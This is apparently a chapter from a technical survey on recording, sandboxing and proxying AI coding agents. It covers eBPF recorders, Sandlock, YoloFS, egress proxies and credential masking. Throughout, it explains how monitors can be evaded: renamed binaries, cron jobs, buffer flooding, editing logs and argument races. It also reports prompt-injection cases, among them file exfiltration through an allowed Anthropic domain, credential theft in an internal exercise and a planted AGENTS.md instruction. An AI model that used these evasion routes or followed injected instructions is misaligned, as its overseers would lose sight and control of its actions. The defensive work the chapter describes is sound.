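The paper mentions only libraries "like OpenSSL", but many agents carry their own encryption code. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the documentation for the released software, Claude Code has BoringSSL built into its program file, so a probe on the system's shared library captures nothing. If AgentSight starts Claude Code itself, it finds the program file and places the probes there. To attach to a copy that is already running, the user has to supply the file's location. AgentSight can't capture the Cursor editor's model traffic this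 way, so it reads the session files that Cursor saves. These are not an independent record, because the application under observation writes them. Kernel events don't depend on decrypting the model traffic, so AgentSight can still record them when decryption fails.

Zheng and colleagues measured the delay by running Claude Code on three developer tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared AgentSight with their own recorder on similar tasks, running each task five times.

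| Task | Without AgentSight (Zheng) | With AgentSight (Zheng) | Added time (Zheng) | Added time (Bao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Overhead averages 2.9% in both sets of results, consistent with the "less than 3%" that Zheng and colleagues advertise, although it was higher on some tasks. The documentation calls this CPU overhead, but the experiment measured completion time. Neither team reports how much the runs varied, and completion time also depends on how quickly the model answers and how many steps the agent takes. In Bao and colleagues' test, compiling was 0.1% faster with a reduced version of their recorder than with no recorder, which must be noise. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but recording probably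 adds a few seconds to a task that takes a minute or two, which few users would notice.

### What a process log misses

Code running in an interpreter such as Node.js or Python can read a secret key, delete files or open a connection without starting another program. In the illustrative record, `prepare.js` could have done all of this and produced only the line for `node scripts/prepare.js`. *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026) describes the same problem on Windows, where people investigating an intrusion can see that PowerShell (the Windows shell and scripting language) ran but not what it connected to. PowerShell can log the scripts it runs, and a similar log inside another interpreter would help, although code running in that interpreter might be able to interfere with it. Recording the interpreter's file and network system calls is more dependable, because the code can't reach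 files or the network without them.

Shells are interpreters too, and run some commands themselves. Bash doesn't start a program for `cd` or, normally, for `echo`, even when the output of `echo` goes into a file. If the harness starts a new shell for every tool call, the text of the command at least appears in that shell's arguments. But if one shell serves every call, as in Anthropic's developer setup, an agent could use `echo` to overwrite a configuration file without starting a process. The harness's log of command strings would include that command, and the Claude Code tutorial has a separate setting that records Bash commands. A process can also fork and keep running the same program. A tool that watches only program starts won't list the copy, as Debian's *execsnoop* manual notes for an older recorder, so a recorder should log forks as well.

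Matching by name is easy to defeat. An agent can copy `curl` to a file called `helper` and run that, or write ten lines of Python that do the same job. Sysmon, Microsoft's activity monitor for Windows, records a hash of each program file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A hash identifies a renamed copy, but changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and the Python version has no known hash to match. Zheng and colleagues gave up filtering by name because an agent that can't use git may reach the same goal with `curl` and Bash. They record every process descended from the agent, whatever its name, so the log includes the renamed program, though somebody still has to recognise what it did.

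Actions on a remote service leave even less evidence in the local record. If an agent deletes a database through a cloud provider's website or programming interface, the deletion happens on the provider's computers. The local record contains the program that sent the request, perhaps with revealing arguments, and a network connection. To learn what happened on the provider's computers, an investigator needs the provider's audit log or an egress proxy that can read the request.

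Agents can also schedule commands to run later. Bao and colleagues had an agent install an hourly job in cron, the Linux scheduler, that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker. When cron started the job, the new process descended from cron, not the agent, so a recorder that follows only the agent's process tree would miss it.

Their recorder, AgentLoupe, handles this by labeling files. When the agent sends a prompt to its model, AgentLoupe assigns a number to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the number, and any file they write gets it too, as does any process that later opens or runs that file. AgentLoupe traced the scheduled job back to the prompt that had led to it. It did the same in a second trial, in which an agent followed an instruction that had been planted during an earlier session in the project's AGENTS.md file, where coding agents look for guidance.

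The main difficulty with labels is that they can spread across much of the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it labels too much or too little. They explain why AgentSight would miss both attacks, but they have not compared the two recorders on those attacks. AgentLoupe increased completion times by between 4.5% and 8%. A simpler approach is to record every process on the machine, which would capture the scheduled job when it ran but would not link it to the agent.

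### Lost and shortened entries

A log can also have gaps because the logging program fell behind. The kernel writes events into a fixed-size buffer, and if the logging program doesn't empty it fast enough, new events are lost. The buffer in the Claude Code tutorial holds fewer than 500 unread events. When it is full, the eBPF program skips new events without counting them, so a reader of the log can't tell that any are missing.

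Falco counts the events it drops. Its documentation gives rough figures from users and warns against taking them too seriously. Rates below about 1,000 events per second per processor usually cause no trouble, while rates above 3,000 become hard to keep up with. The documentation suggests accepting a loss of 1–2% on a small group of busy servers. That loss may be acceptable for detecting intrusions, which tend to leave many traces, but it is too high for proving that an agent never ran a particular program. An attacker might also flood the buffer just before an event they want to hide.

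Using larger buffers and recording fewer kinds of events both help the log lose fewer events. Program starts are far rarer than file events. The manual page for bcc's *execsnoop(8)* gives an expected rate of fewer than 1,000 program starts per second, with negligible overhead, so a log of program starts alone should seldom lose anything.

Recorders also shorten long commands. The tutorial's program keeps at most 256 bytes of arguments, bcc's tool keeps 19 arguments after the program's name, and the bpftrace tool keeps 16 words. An agent could push the important part of a command past any of these limits, on purpose or because agents write long commands. Every recorder should at least mark the commands it shortens, as bcc's tool does by printing an ellipsis when it detects that it has cut something off.

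### Keeping the log where the agent cannot change it

A complete log is of little use as evidence if the agent can edit it, and AgentSight's default settings protect its log poorly. According to eunomia-bpf, AgentSight's `record` command saves the database in the current directory, which for a coding agent is usually the project folder. Linux lets a folder's owner delete or rename the files in it, even files that belong to the administrator account. An agent could delete the log by accident while cleaning up files that git doesn't track. AgentSight's background monitor saves to the user's home directory, which has the same weakness unless a sandbox keeps the agent out of it.

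The log should be in a folder that belongs to a different account and that the agent cannot write to. The recorder should also send each event to another machine as it occurs, using credentials that can add entries but not change or delete them. The earlier entries will then survive if something stops the recorder. A regular signal from the recorder would let the other machine distinguish a stopped recorder from an idle agent.

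The recorder needs more rights than the agent. Loading eBPF probes normally requires administrator rights, and AgentSight can grant them to the probes alone while the agent runs as an ordinary user. Without them, AgentSight's live view falls back on periodic lists of running processes and the agents' own session files. A periodic list would almost certainly miss a program like Tetragon's `whoami`, which ran for about a millisecond. Giving the agent administrator rights is worse, because it could then stop the recorder or remove its probes. A developer can do this unintentionally by running an unconfined agent under an account that can become administrator without a password. The recorder also adds a risk, because a flaw in a program with such wide powers could expose the whole machine.

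The type of sandbox determines where the recorder can run. A container shares the host's kernel, so a recorder on the host can observe the processes inside the container. The host can't observe the processes inside a virtual machine, such as the one Claude Cowork first used, so the recorder has to run inside the virtual machine. An agent with administrator rights there could interfere with the recorder, which makes it more important to send events out immediately.

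### Windows and macOS

Windows can record each new process in its security log as event 4688, but it omits the command line by default. Turner's *Command line process auditing* explains how to include it and warns that anyone who can read the log will then see every argument in plain text, including passwords. The same caution applies to execution records on any system.

Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes a more detailed alternative that is now an optional part of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. Sysmon records the full command lines of a process and its parent, along with hashes and an identifier that stays unique when Windows reuses a process number. It can also log network connections, and Windows can forward its events to a central machine. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026) notes that the built-in version is off by default.

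Apple's *Endpoint Security* documentation describes a macOS interface that reports forks and program starts to security software. According to Apple's *es_event_exec_t* reference page, each report of a program start includes the program's arguments, its environment variables and the files it already has open. macOS can also lose events. A developer's forum question, *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, quotes Apple's explanation that the kernel may generate more events than the software can handle. It also points to the sequence numbers in Apple's event messages, where a gap would reveal a loss.

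The `eslogger` command, included with macOS, prints these events, so a user doesn't have to write security software to see them. It needs administrator rights and permission to read the whole disk, and Apple's *eslogger(1)* manual cautions that it lacks the protection against tampering that macOS gives to installed system extensions. `eslogger` can only report events, while software that uses the Endpoint Security interface directly can also make macOS hold certain events, including program starts, until the software authorises them.

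## Stopping a command at the sandbox boundary to inspect it

Someone reading a log may find that a test run downloaded an archive, but by then the download has finished. Linux and macOS can also hold a program before it starts while other software decides whether to let it run. That software can read the arguments that the process has passed to the kernel.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox that stops agents' commands at its boundary to inspect them, without needing administrator rights. It combines three kernel facilities. Landlock sets fixed limits on files and network ports, seccomp filters limit which system calls a process can make, and seccomp user notification pauses a system call.

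### Fixed limits and the pause

Landlock lets a process restrict itself. A rule names either a folder and the actions allowed there, such as reading, writing or executing files, or a network port the process may use. The kernel refuses every other action of the kinds the rules cover. Child processes inherit these limits, and a process can add limits but never remove them (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*).

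Landlock's limits are fairly coarse. A rule can allow connections to port 443, the usual port for secure websites, but can't restrict them to particular servers. Landlock also can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions or checking its size, and the process can still use any file it opened before the limits took effect.

Landlock also helps protect whatever is observing the agent. A confined process can't use `ptrace` to take control of a process outside the sandbox. A further setting stops the confined process from sending signals to outside processes, including the signal that would kill a supervisor running under the same user account.

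A seccomp filter is a small program inside the kernel that checks each system call a process makes. It can forbid some calls completely, such as the one that mounts a disk. But it can't check which program an `execve` call would start. The call passes the program's name and arguments as memory addresses, and the filter can't read the memory at those addresses.

User notification fills that gap by passing the call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the memory. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel suspends the thread that made the call before the call runs. (A process can run several threads at once, all sharing its memory.) The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments, reads whatever it needs from the thread's memory, and then has the kernel either carry out the call or skip it and return a result or an error.

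If the supervisor stops running, any call it was meant to handle fails, as the manual's sample program shows. An attacker who crashes the supervisor therefore can't start any more programs, whereas crashing a recorder lets the agent keep running unobserved.

### One program start in Sandlock

In the illustrative test run, a Jest worker started `curl -o data.tar fileserver/data.tar`. Suppose that the harness had run `npm test` through Sandlock.

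Sandlock would first create a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, then starts the shell or npm. Every later process in the test run inherits the same limits.

When the worker's child process calls `execve` to start curl, the filter sends the call to the supervisor and the kernel suspends the thread. The supervisor stops anything else that could alter the thread's memory, then reads the argument vector. It passes the arguments and the IDs of the process and its parent to a callback, a function the harness's developer wrote. The callback can allow the call, allow it and flag it for review, or refuse it with an error. It can also tighten the limits for the rest of the run, for example by cutting off the network. If the callback allows the call, the kernel carries it out and curl starts.

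The supervisor pauses every program in the run before it starts, so the callback can check the child processes that ShellPlan's guarantee does not cover. A developer could also have the callback show each argument vector in an approval dialog, so that the user reads what the process passed to the kernel instead of the agent's description. But one approved `npm test` could produce ten dialogs, so in practice a callback has to decide most cases automatically.

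The argument vector doesn't reliably identify the program, because the calling process chooses every word of it, including the first, which by convention is the program's name. A process could start curl with `ls` as the first word, and the callback would receive `ls -o data.tar fileserver/data.tar`. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), the documentation for using Sandlock from Go, explains that the callback deliberately receives no file paths. An eBPF recorder that logs the program file's path would show that curl ran, so it is worth running one alongside Sandlock.

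### The race between check and use

When the supervisor allows a call to continue, the kernel reads the arguments again from the process's memory. Suppose one thread asks to start `git status`, and the supervisor reads the arguments and approves the call. Before the kernel reads them, a second thread replaces `status` with `push`. The kernel then starts `git push`, which sends the project's saved changes to another machine.

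Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Unlike the disagreements between a command checker and a shell, it can happen even if both readers interpret words the same way, because the words change between readings.

*seccomp_unotify.2* states that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk strengthened the manual's warnings after a report from Google's Jann Horn. A supervisor should let a call continue only if some other mechanism would block the call if an attacker changed its arguments.

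Sandlock avoids the race for network connections that need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself on the process's behalf. The original call never runs, so changing its arguments has no effect.

This doesn't work for starting programs, because `execve` replaces the program of whichever process calls it, so a supervisor that made the call would replace itself. Instead, Sandlock finds every thread and process that shares the caller's memory and freezes them with `ptrace` before it reads the arguments. It also tracks new threads and processes from the moment they are created, so that it doesn't miss any. If it can't freeze them all, it doesn't let the program start. Freezing can fail when Yama, a Linux security module, forbids `ptrace`, and it might also fail when an agent has already attached a debugger to the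 program.

Researchers have long known about such races. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) catalogued the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building Janus, an early sandbox that approved or refused system calls. His five categories are copying the operating system's state or logic incorrectly, overlooking indirect routes to a resource, races, blocking only part of a complicated interface, and the side effects of refusing a call.

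Janus avoided the argument race by copying the arguments into kernel memory before checking them, which required an addition to the kernel. It still didn't support multithreaded programs, because threads share a working directory as well as memory. One thread could change the directory after Janus had approved another thread's request to open a file there. Garfinkel noted that relatively few Linux programs used threads at the time. Excluding multithreaded programs would be much less practical for a coding agent today, since Node.js, which runs npm and Jest, uses threads.

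Freezing a program's memory doesn't prevent a separate race involving file paths. A path can lead through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, and an unrelated process can point the link to a different file after the supervisor has checked it. Garfinkel describes three successive rules for blocking this attack, each of which left a gap. Sandlock avoids the problem by not passing paths to the callback and having Landlock enforce the path rules when the kernel opens the file.

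Indirect routes are harder to rule out. A confined process may be able to get an unconfined program to act for it, for example by adding a job to cron's schedule, so the file rules must keep it away from cron's files. Many background services also accept requests through Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Some appear as files, and Landlock could not restrict connections to them before version 9 of its interface. Sandlock requires only version 6, so on a kernel that lacks version 9, something other than Landlock has to block those connections.

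Refusing a call can also cause trouble. Garfinkel found several programs that, when refused a call to give up administrator rights, ignored the error and kept running with those rights. One mistake by Janus's developers went unnoticed for several years, although they were experienced Unix programmers and other people had reviewed the code. Researchers are still working on these problems. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) propose a system called K23 to solve some of them.

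### Why the fixed limits have to provide the security

Even when the supervisor reads the arguments correctly, it can infer little from them about what a hostile program will do. Wang and Zheng call argument inspection "an observation and policy-tightening signal, not a containment boundary". Matching programs by name is as easy to evade here as in a log. Multikernel's sample callback refuses any program start whose arguments contain "curl", which would stop a careless agent but miss a renamed copy of curl. Network rules that forbid connections to the attacker's server block them regardless of which program tries to connect.

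For the same reason, it's safer to use the callback to remove permissions than to grant them. Installing a project's packages usually requires the network, while running its tests often doesn't, so a callback can cut off the network when it recognises the test program. If hostile code disguises the test program, the network stays on, which is no worse than having no callback. But if the callback gave network access to anything that looked like a package installer, hostile code could get it by imitating one. Sandlock lets a callback grant network access, but only up to a maximum that the developer fixed at the start. That maximum should be acceptable even if every callback decision is wrong.

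A harness often doesn't need to recognise the test program, because it can run `npm install` in a sandbox with network access and `npm test` in another without it. Wang and Zheng also describe joining several sandboxes with pipes, which carry the output of one command to the next. One command could then read a private file while another contacted a server, and neither could do both. This would limit the damage from a prompt injection, because an injected instruction could use only the permissions of the command it had taken over. However, hostile code can still choose what it sends through the pipe, and the developer has to divide the permissions sensibly.

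The kernel's Landlock rules cover ports but not servers, so Sandlock's supervisor has to enforce the list of permitted servers, along with the rules for web requests. Reading the address only once removes the race, but another bug in the supervisor could still let a forbidden connection through.

The limits also apply only to processes inside the sandbox. In Codex, commands that matched an allow rule ran outside it, as did the git process that Codex itself started in Li's experiment. Sandlock has a second mode that might have helped with git, because it applies Landlock's file limits to the harness itself, and git would have inherited them. But the supervisor isn't available in that mode, so nothing would have stopped the program for inspection before it ran.

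Landlock can log the actions it refuses, so a reviewer can see which limits an agent ran into. By default, it logs them only for the program that set the limits, not for programs that start later. A sandbox that sets limits and then starts an agent's command has to turn on logging for those later programs. Salaün advises doing so only when the programs should normally stay within the limits, because otherwise routine refusals may fill the log.

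### What Wang and Zheng measured

Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock adds about 5 ms to the time needed to start and finish `/bin/echo`, a program that prints a line of text, for a total of about 6 ms. The container software Docker took about 44 times as long. These are medians of 20 runs on one workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory.

The benchmark used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the 5 ms doesn't include the time a callback takes to decide on each program start. Another Sandlock test gives a rough estimate of part of the time a callback adds. Sandlock created 1,000 confined copies of a process in about 530 ms, and turning the callback off increased the rate by about 30%. The callback therefore added about a tenth of a millisecond per new process, or about 1 ms for a test run with ten processes. This estimate excludes the time the callback takes to decide, which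 could be much longer if it consults a language model.

Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database server, and found no measurable slowdown. But a database server starts few new programs, so this result is little evidence of how much holding each program start would slow a software build, which starts many. Passing network messages through the supervisor raised the typical round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. This would make little difference to an agent, since a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

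Sandlock passed all ten checks of its protection. It blocked commands from reading or writing files outside the permitted folders and from connecting to a server that wasn't on the list, and it allowed the corresponding permitted actions. It kept one command in a pipeline out of a private folder that another could read. It also enforced limits on memory and the number of processes. These checks show that the basic rules work on one machine. None of them involved changing a command's arguments while the supervisor was holding it, so confidence in the defence against the race has to come from the design, not from a published test.

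Python, Node.js, pytest and the build tool make all ran without changes once Sandlock gave them access to their temporary folders. The Sandlock paper leaves a broader compatibility study to future work. Sandlock runs only on Linux and by default requires kernel version 6.12 or later. A developer can run it on an older kernel by accepting weaker protections or switching some off.

### What the host can observe in each type of sandbox

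Sandlock confines ordinary processes on the host. Other types of sandbox put more between the agent and the host's kernel, which changes what an outside observer can learn. The start-up times below are Wang and Zheng's own figures. Wang and Zheng describe tests of only Sandlock and Docker, so their figures for gVisor and Firecracker are best treated as rough guides.

| Type of sandbox | Start-up time | What a recorder on the host can observe | Where a supervisor can hold a program start |
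|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | about 6 ms | Every process, its arguments, and its file and network calls | On the host |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | about 300 ms | The same, though file paths and process numbers may differ from those inside the container | On the host, if the container software forwards the call |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | about 200 ms | gVisor's own system calls, but not each program start inside it | Inside gVisor |
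| MicroVM (Firecracker) | about 100 ms | The virtual machine's process, its disk activity and its network traffic | Inside the virtual machine |

A process sandbox and a container both use the host's kernel, so a recorder there can log every command. Docker can also forward selected system calls to a supervisor through user notification, although it lacks Sandlock's callback for inspecting a program's arguments. But untrusted code makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape the sandbox and possibly stop the recorder. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude kernel flaws from the attacks that Sandlock is meant to resist.

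Google's gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's processes and the host. When one of those processes calls `execve`, gVisor handles the call, so the host's kernel doesn't record a new program starting. The host can still log gVisor's own system calls, but it would be hard to work out the agent's commands from them, so an observer needs gVisor itself to report each program start. gVisor isolates the agent better than an ordinary container does, but Wang and Zheng warn that it slows system calls and that some build tools may not run properly on it.

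A microVM is a small virtual machine. It isolates an agent more strongly than the other three, and Wang and Zheng recommend one for running hostile code on a machine that several customers share. But as with Claude Cowork, the host can't observe individual commands unless something inside the virtual machine reports them.

Start-up times matter most when every command gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng expect an agent to run code dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each would take nine seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take less than a fifth of a second. But a harness can keep one container or virtual machine running for a whole session, so the delay occurs only once. The choice of sandbox then depends more on the strength of the isolation and on what the host can observe.

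A developer could combine the two by running Sandlock inside a microVM that has a recent enough Linux kernel. The supervisor would hold and inspect each program start, and if the agent broke through that kernel, the virtual machine would still contain it. As with a recorder, the agent should not have administrator rights inside the virtual machine. If the agent disabled all reporting from inside, the host could no longer log its commands, but it could still log the virtual machine's network traffic and save copies of its disk.

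## Observing file changes and network traffic

A reviewer can often learn more from a command's effects than from its text. The command `python3 setup.py` runs a script that might be a thousand lines long, but a list of the files it changed and the servers it contacted may fit on one screen.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an approval dialog that showed a command but not its effects contributed to the problem. In 68% of the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these reports can't show how often agents cause damage, but they do show what kinds of damage to look for.

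One of the paper's examples is `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust project. Suppose the project uses a malicious package whose build script edits the user's shell startup file and reads the private key they use to log in to other machines. The approval dialog would show only `cargo build`, which looks harmless. A list of changed files would include the startup file, which an ordinary build has no reason to touch. But it wouldn't include the key, because reading a file doesn't change it. To catch the theft, the sandbox also has to control reads or watch the network.

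### Holding file changes for review

Copy-on-write lets an agent work on files without altering the originals. When a program opens a file to change it, the sandbox copies the file into a separate layer and sends the writes to the copy. Programs that later read the file get the copy, so the agent can test its edits. When a program deletes a file, the sandbox only marks it as deleted in the layer. A directory listing combines the originals with the layer, so the folder looks ordinary to the agent.

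When the agent finishes, the sandbox can compare the layer with the originals and list every difference. A person or a program then reviews the list and either commits the changes to the originals or discards the layer.

Sandlock has two ways of doing this. By default, its supervisor, the process that also holds program starts, intercepts each system call that opens, renames or deletes a file, and redirects writes to a separate folder. The other method uses BranchFS, a filesystem that captures the writes itself. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), also by Wang and Zheng, reports that BranchFS creates a new layer in under 350 microseconds and commits small changes in under a millisecond. Those figures exclude the reading and writing in between, which takes up most of a session. BranchFS also lets an agent try several solutions in parallel layers. Once one layer commits, BranchFS invalidates the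 others.

With either method, the developer can have Sandlock commit the changes when the command ends, discard them, or keep them for inspection. Sandlock also has a dry-run mode for previewing changes. A developer who chooses automatic commits gets little benefit from the capture, because nobody reviews the changes before they are committed.

Programmers already use git to review and reverse changes, but it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include secrets. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and attacks they studied did harm outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

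YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that covers every file the agent can reach. It holds all changes until the user commits them, and by default takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what that command changed and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. An agent influenced by a prompt injection might not undo anything, so it matters that YoloFS doesn't let agents commit their own changes.

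Snapshots could slow a filesystem down if every file lookup had to search through a growing stack of layers. YoloFS avoids this by keeping only the current state in the kernel and writing the history to a separate journal. Renaming a large file is also fast, because YoloFS records the new name without copying the contents.

The list of differences also has to be readable. A line-by-line comparison suits program code but is useless for a spreadsheet. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace for office agents that shows changes to spreadsheets by row and cell, changes to presentations by slide, and changes to other binary files as before-and-after previews. The workspace also records a hash of the original file with each change, which can make it possible to detect that somebody else has edited the file in the meantime. Even a readable list can be too long, since installing packages may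 add thousands of files, and a user who tires of approval dialogs may also tire of reading differences.

### What discarding the layer cannot undo

Copy-on-write would have helped with most of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' sample. Unwanted writes made up 44% and deletions 39%, and in either case the original would have survived in the base filesystem. The remaining 17% leaked secrets, which discarding the copy-on-write layer can't reverse.

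YoloFS therefore asks the user before any program reads a sensitive file that no rule covers. This is another approval dialog, but the filesystem supplies the file's path and the type of access, so neither the agent's description nor the wording of the command can disguise them.

A network request can't be undone once it is sent. If an agent publishes a package and the user then discards the file changes, the package stays public. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock captures file effects but not network effects. They suggest having a proxy hold outgoing web requests until the user commits the file changes. That could work for posting a comment, but not for downloading a package, because the command needs the reply before it can continue. For most requests, the sandbox has to allow or block them before the data leaves.

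### What an egress proxy records

An egress proxy can make that decision only if traffic can't go around it. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs each command without a direct network connection, so traffic can leave only through the proxy. Anthropic notes that most database drivers ignore the settings that direct programs to the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved server. This is inconvenient, but it also means a program can't avoid the check by ignoring those settings.

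NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, logs each attempted connection. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026), each entry contains the destination, the port, the program that attempted the connection and the proxy's decision. Despite its title, the page describes a log only for network calls, and for files it describes limits enforced by Landlock.

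In the illustrative test run, a Jest worker used curl to download an archive from `fileserver`. OpenShell's log entry would list that server, port 80 and the path to the curl program. It would probably also show that the request was refused, because OpenShell by default blocks internal addresses, which companies often use for databases and other private services. To let the tests use the file server, an administrator would have to add its address to the policy.

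According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the proxy identifies the program making a connection by getting the location of its file from the kernel, so a misleading argument vector can't disguise it. The proxy also checks which programs started the program, and refuses the connection if the file has changed since its first use. A policy can therefore let git contact GitHub but stop a test runner from doing so.

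In Wang and Zheng's test, having Sandlock's supervisor check traffic added about 35 microseconds to a typical round trip, and the slowest 1% of round trips took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33. Rules that restrict only ports add no delay per message, because the kernel enforces them without the supervisor. The test didn't cover decrypting web requests, which takes extra work.

### Reading encrypted traffic

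Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. A proxy that passes this traffic along without decrypting it can't distinguish a download from an upload of the user's source code, except perhaps by the amount of data. The proxy also relies on the program to name the server it is connecting to, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to get around a check based only on that name.

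To read encrypted traffic, the proxy must make one encrypted connection with the program and another with the real server, and read each request in between. The program would normally reject its connection to the proxy, because it requires a certificate, a signed proof of the server's identity, from an authority it trusts. The sandbox therefore needs its own certificate authority, and the programs inside must trust it. OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox and sets environment variables that point Node.js, curl and other software to its certificate.

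| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and port | Yes | Yes |
| Program making the connection | Yes, if the proxy can look up the process | Yes, under the same condition |
| Type of request and path on the server | No | Yes |
| Data sent and received | Only the amount | Yes |
| Credential used | No | Yes, if it is in the request |

A proxy can decrypt traffic without checking it. OpenShell decrypts TLS by default but inspects individual requests only where the policy requires it, and it initially logs violations without blocking them. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules in this logging mode before switching to one that blocks violations. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting lets it do so to handle credentials, but doesn't add content filtering. Sandlock can apply rules to the contents of encrypted web requests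 only if the user installs its certificate authority.

Some services also require the program's own certificate, which a proxy can't normally present, so OpenShell lets administrators turn decryption off for those servers. Decryption also exposes passwords and private data to the proxy, so the proxy should be well protected, and its log shouldn't contain whole requests unless somebody needs them.

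### Checking a git operation before adding the credential

Even the full address of a server reveals little about what an agent is doing there. For example, a programmer may want an agent to save its work to one branch (a separate line of changes) on GitHub without letting it overwrite the main branch, but both operations go to the same server.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that can distinguish them. In Claude Code on the web, the agent works in a sandbox on a remote machine, where git has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the content of each git request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

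Hostile code in the sandbox can't steal the real token, because the token never enters the sandbox. It also can't use the proxy to push to another branch. It might still push bad code to the permitted branch, since the checks Anthropic describes cover the credential, branch and repository, but not the quality of the code. Somebody still has to review the changes before merging them.

Claude Code can also hide credentials on a user's own machine, which Anthropic calls masking. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to permitted servers. The proxy must decrypt these requests to alter their contents. Users should name the servers that need each credential, because otherwise the proxy will substitute it in requests to every server on the allowed list.

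### When an approved destination is not enough

In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure in Claude Cowork. The product's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could make Claude upload other files there to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on its list of allowed servers.

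Anthropic had treated its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, but now says such a list is better understood as "a capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. An attacker can store files on a file-storage service just as its customers can, so a well-known company's domain isn't necessarily safe.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and accepts only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's credential no longer works. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Like a recorder inside the virtual machine, the proxy presumably depends on the agent not having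 administrator rights.

A second case came from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code an ordinary-looking set of instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The user had typed the instructions, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic doesn't report a specific product change after this exercise. It concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on access to the credential files would have stopped the theft.

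Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, it restricts network access, starting with an empty list of allowed domains, but it lets commands read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks those reads.

Narrower approvals reduce the problem. OpenAI says its own network policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a command can list the extra servers it needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs, which stops permissions from accumulating over a session. However, each approval still covers a server rather than a particular use of it.

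### Files that take effect later

The sandbox checks network traffic when a program sends it, but a file the agent writes may do nothing for days and then affect a program outside the sandbox. For example, Git runs hooks, code editors read project settings, and a shell runs its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal. These programs run with the user's full permissions, so the file can make them do things the sandbox would have blocked.

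The harness can be one of these programs. Anthropic received reports that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one case, a hook in a downloaded project would have run automatically at startup. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has accepted the folder.

For this reason, sandboxes commonly block writes to certain files even inside folders where the agent may otherwise write. The table compares Claude Code's list of these files with the one in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

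| File in a writable folder | Program that may use it later | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and settings | Git | Blocks writes | Makes all of `.git` read-only |
| The agent's settings and skills | The harness | Blocks writes | Makes `.codex` and `.agents` read-only if they exist |
| Editor settings (`.vscode`, `.idea`) | The user's code editor | Blocks writes | Not listed |
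| Shell startup files | The user's shell | Blocks writes | Not listed |

Codex's rule for git is simpler and stricter, but it stops an agent from committing inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can make git run other programs, so ordinary commits still work. To exempt a single protected path, Claude Code users have to turn off all the sandbox's file limits.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, considers it mandatory to block writes to configuration files, wherever the files are. Zhong and colleagues' reports support this advice. They describe agents that changed an editor's security settings, which they could do because the harness allowed all writes inside the project.

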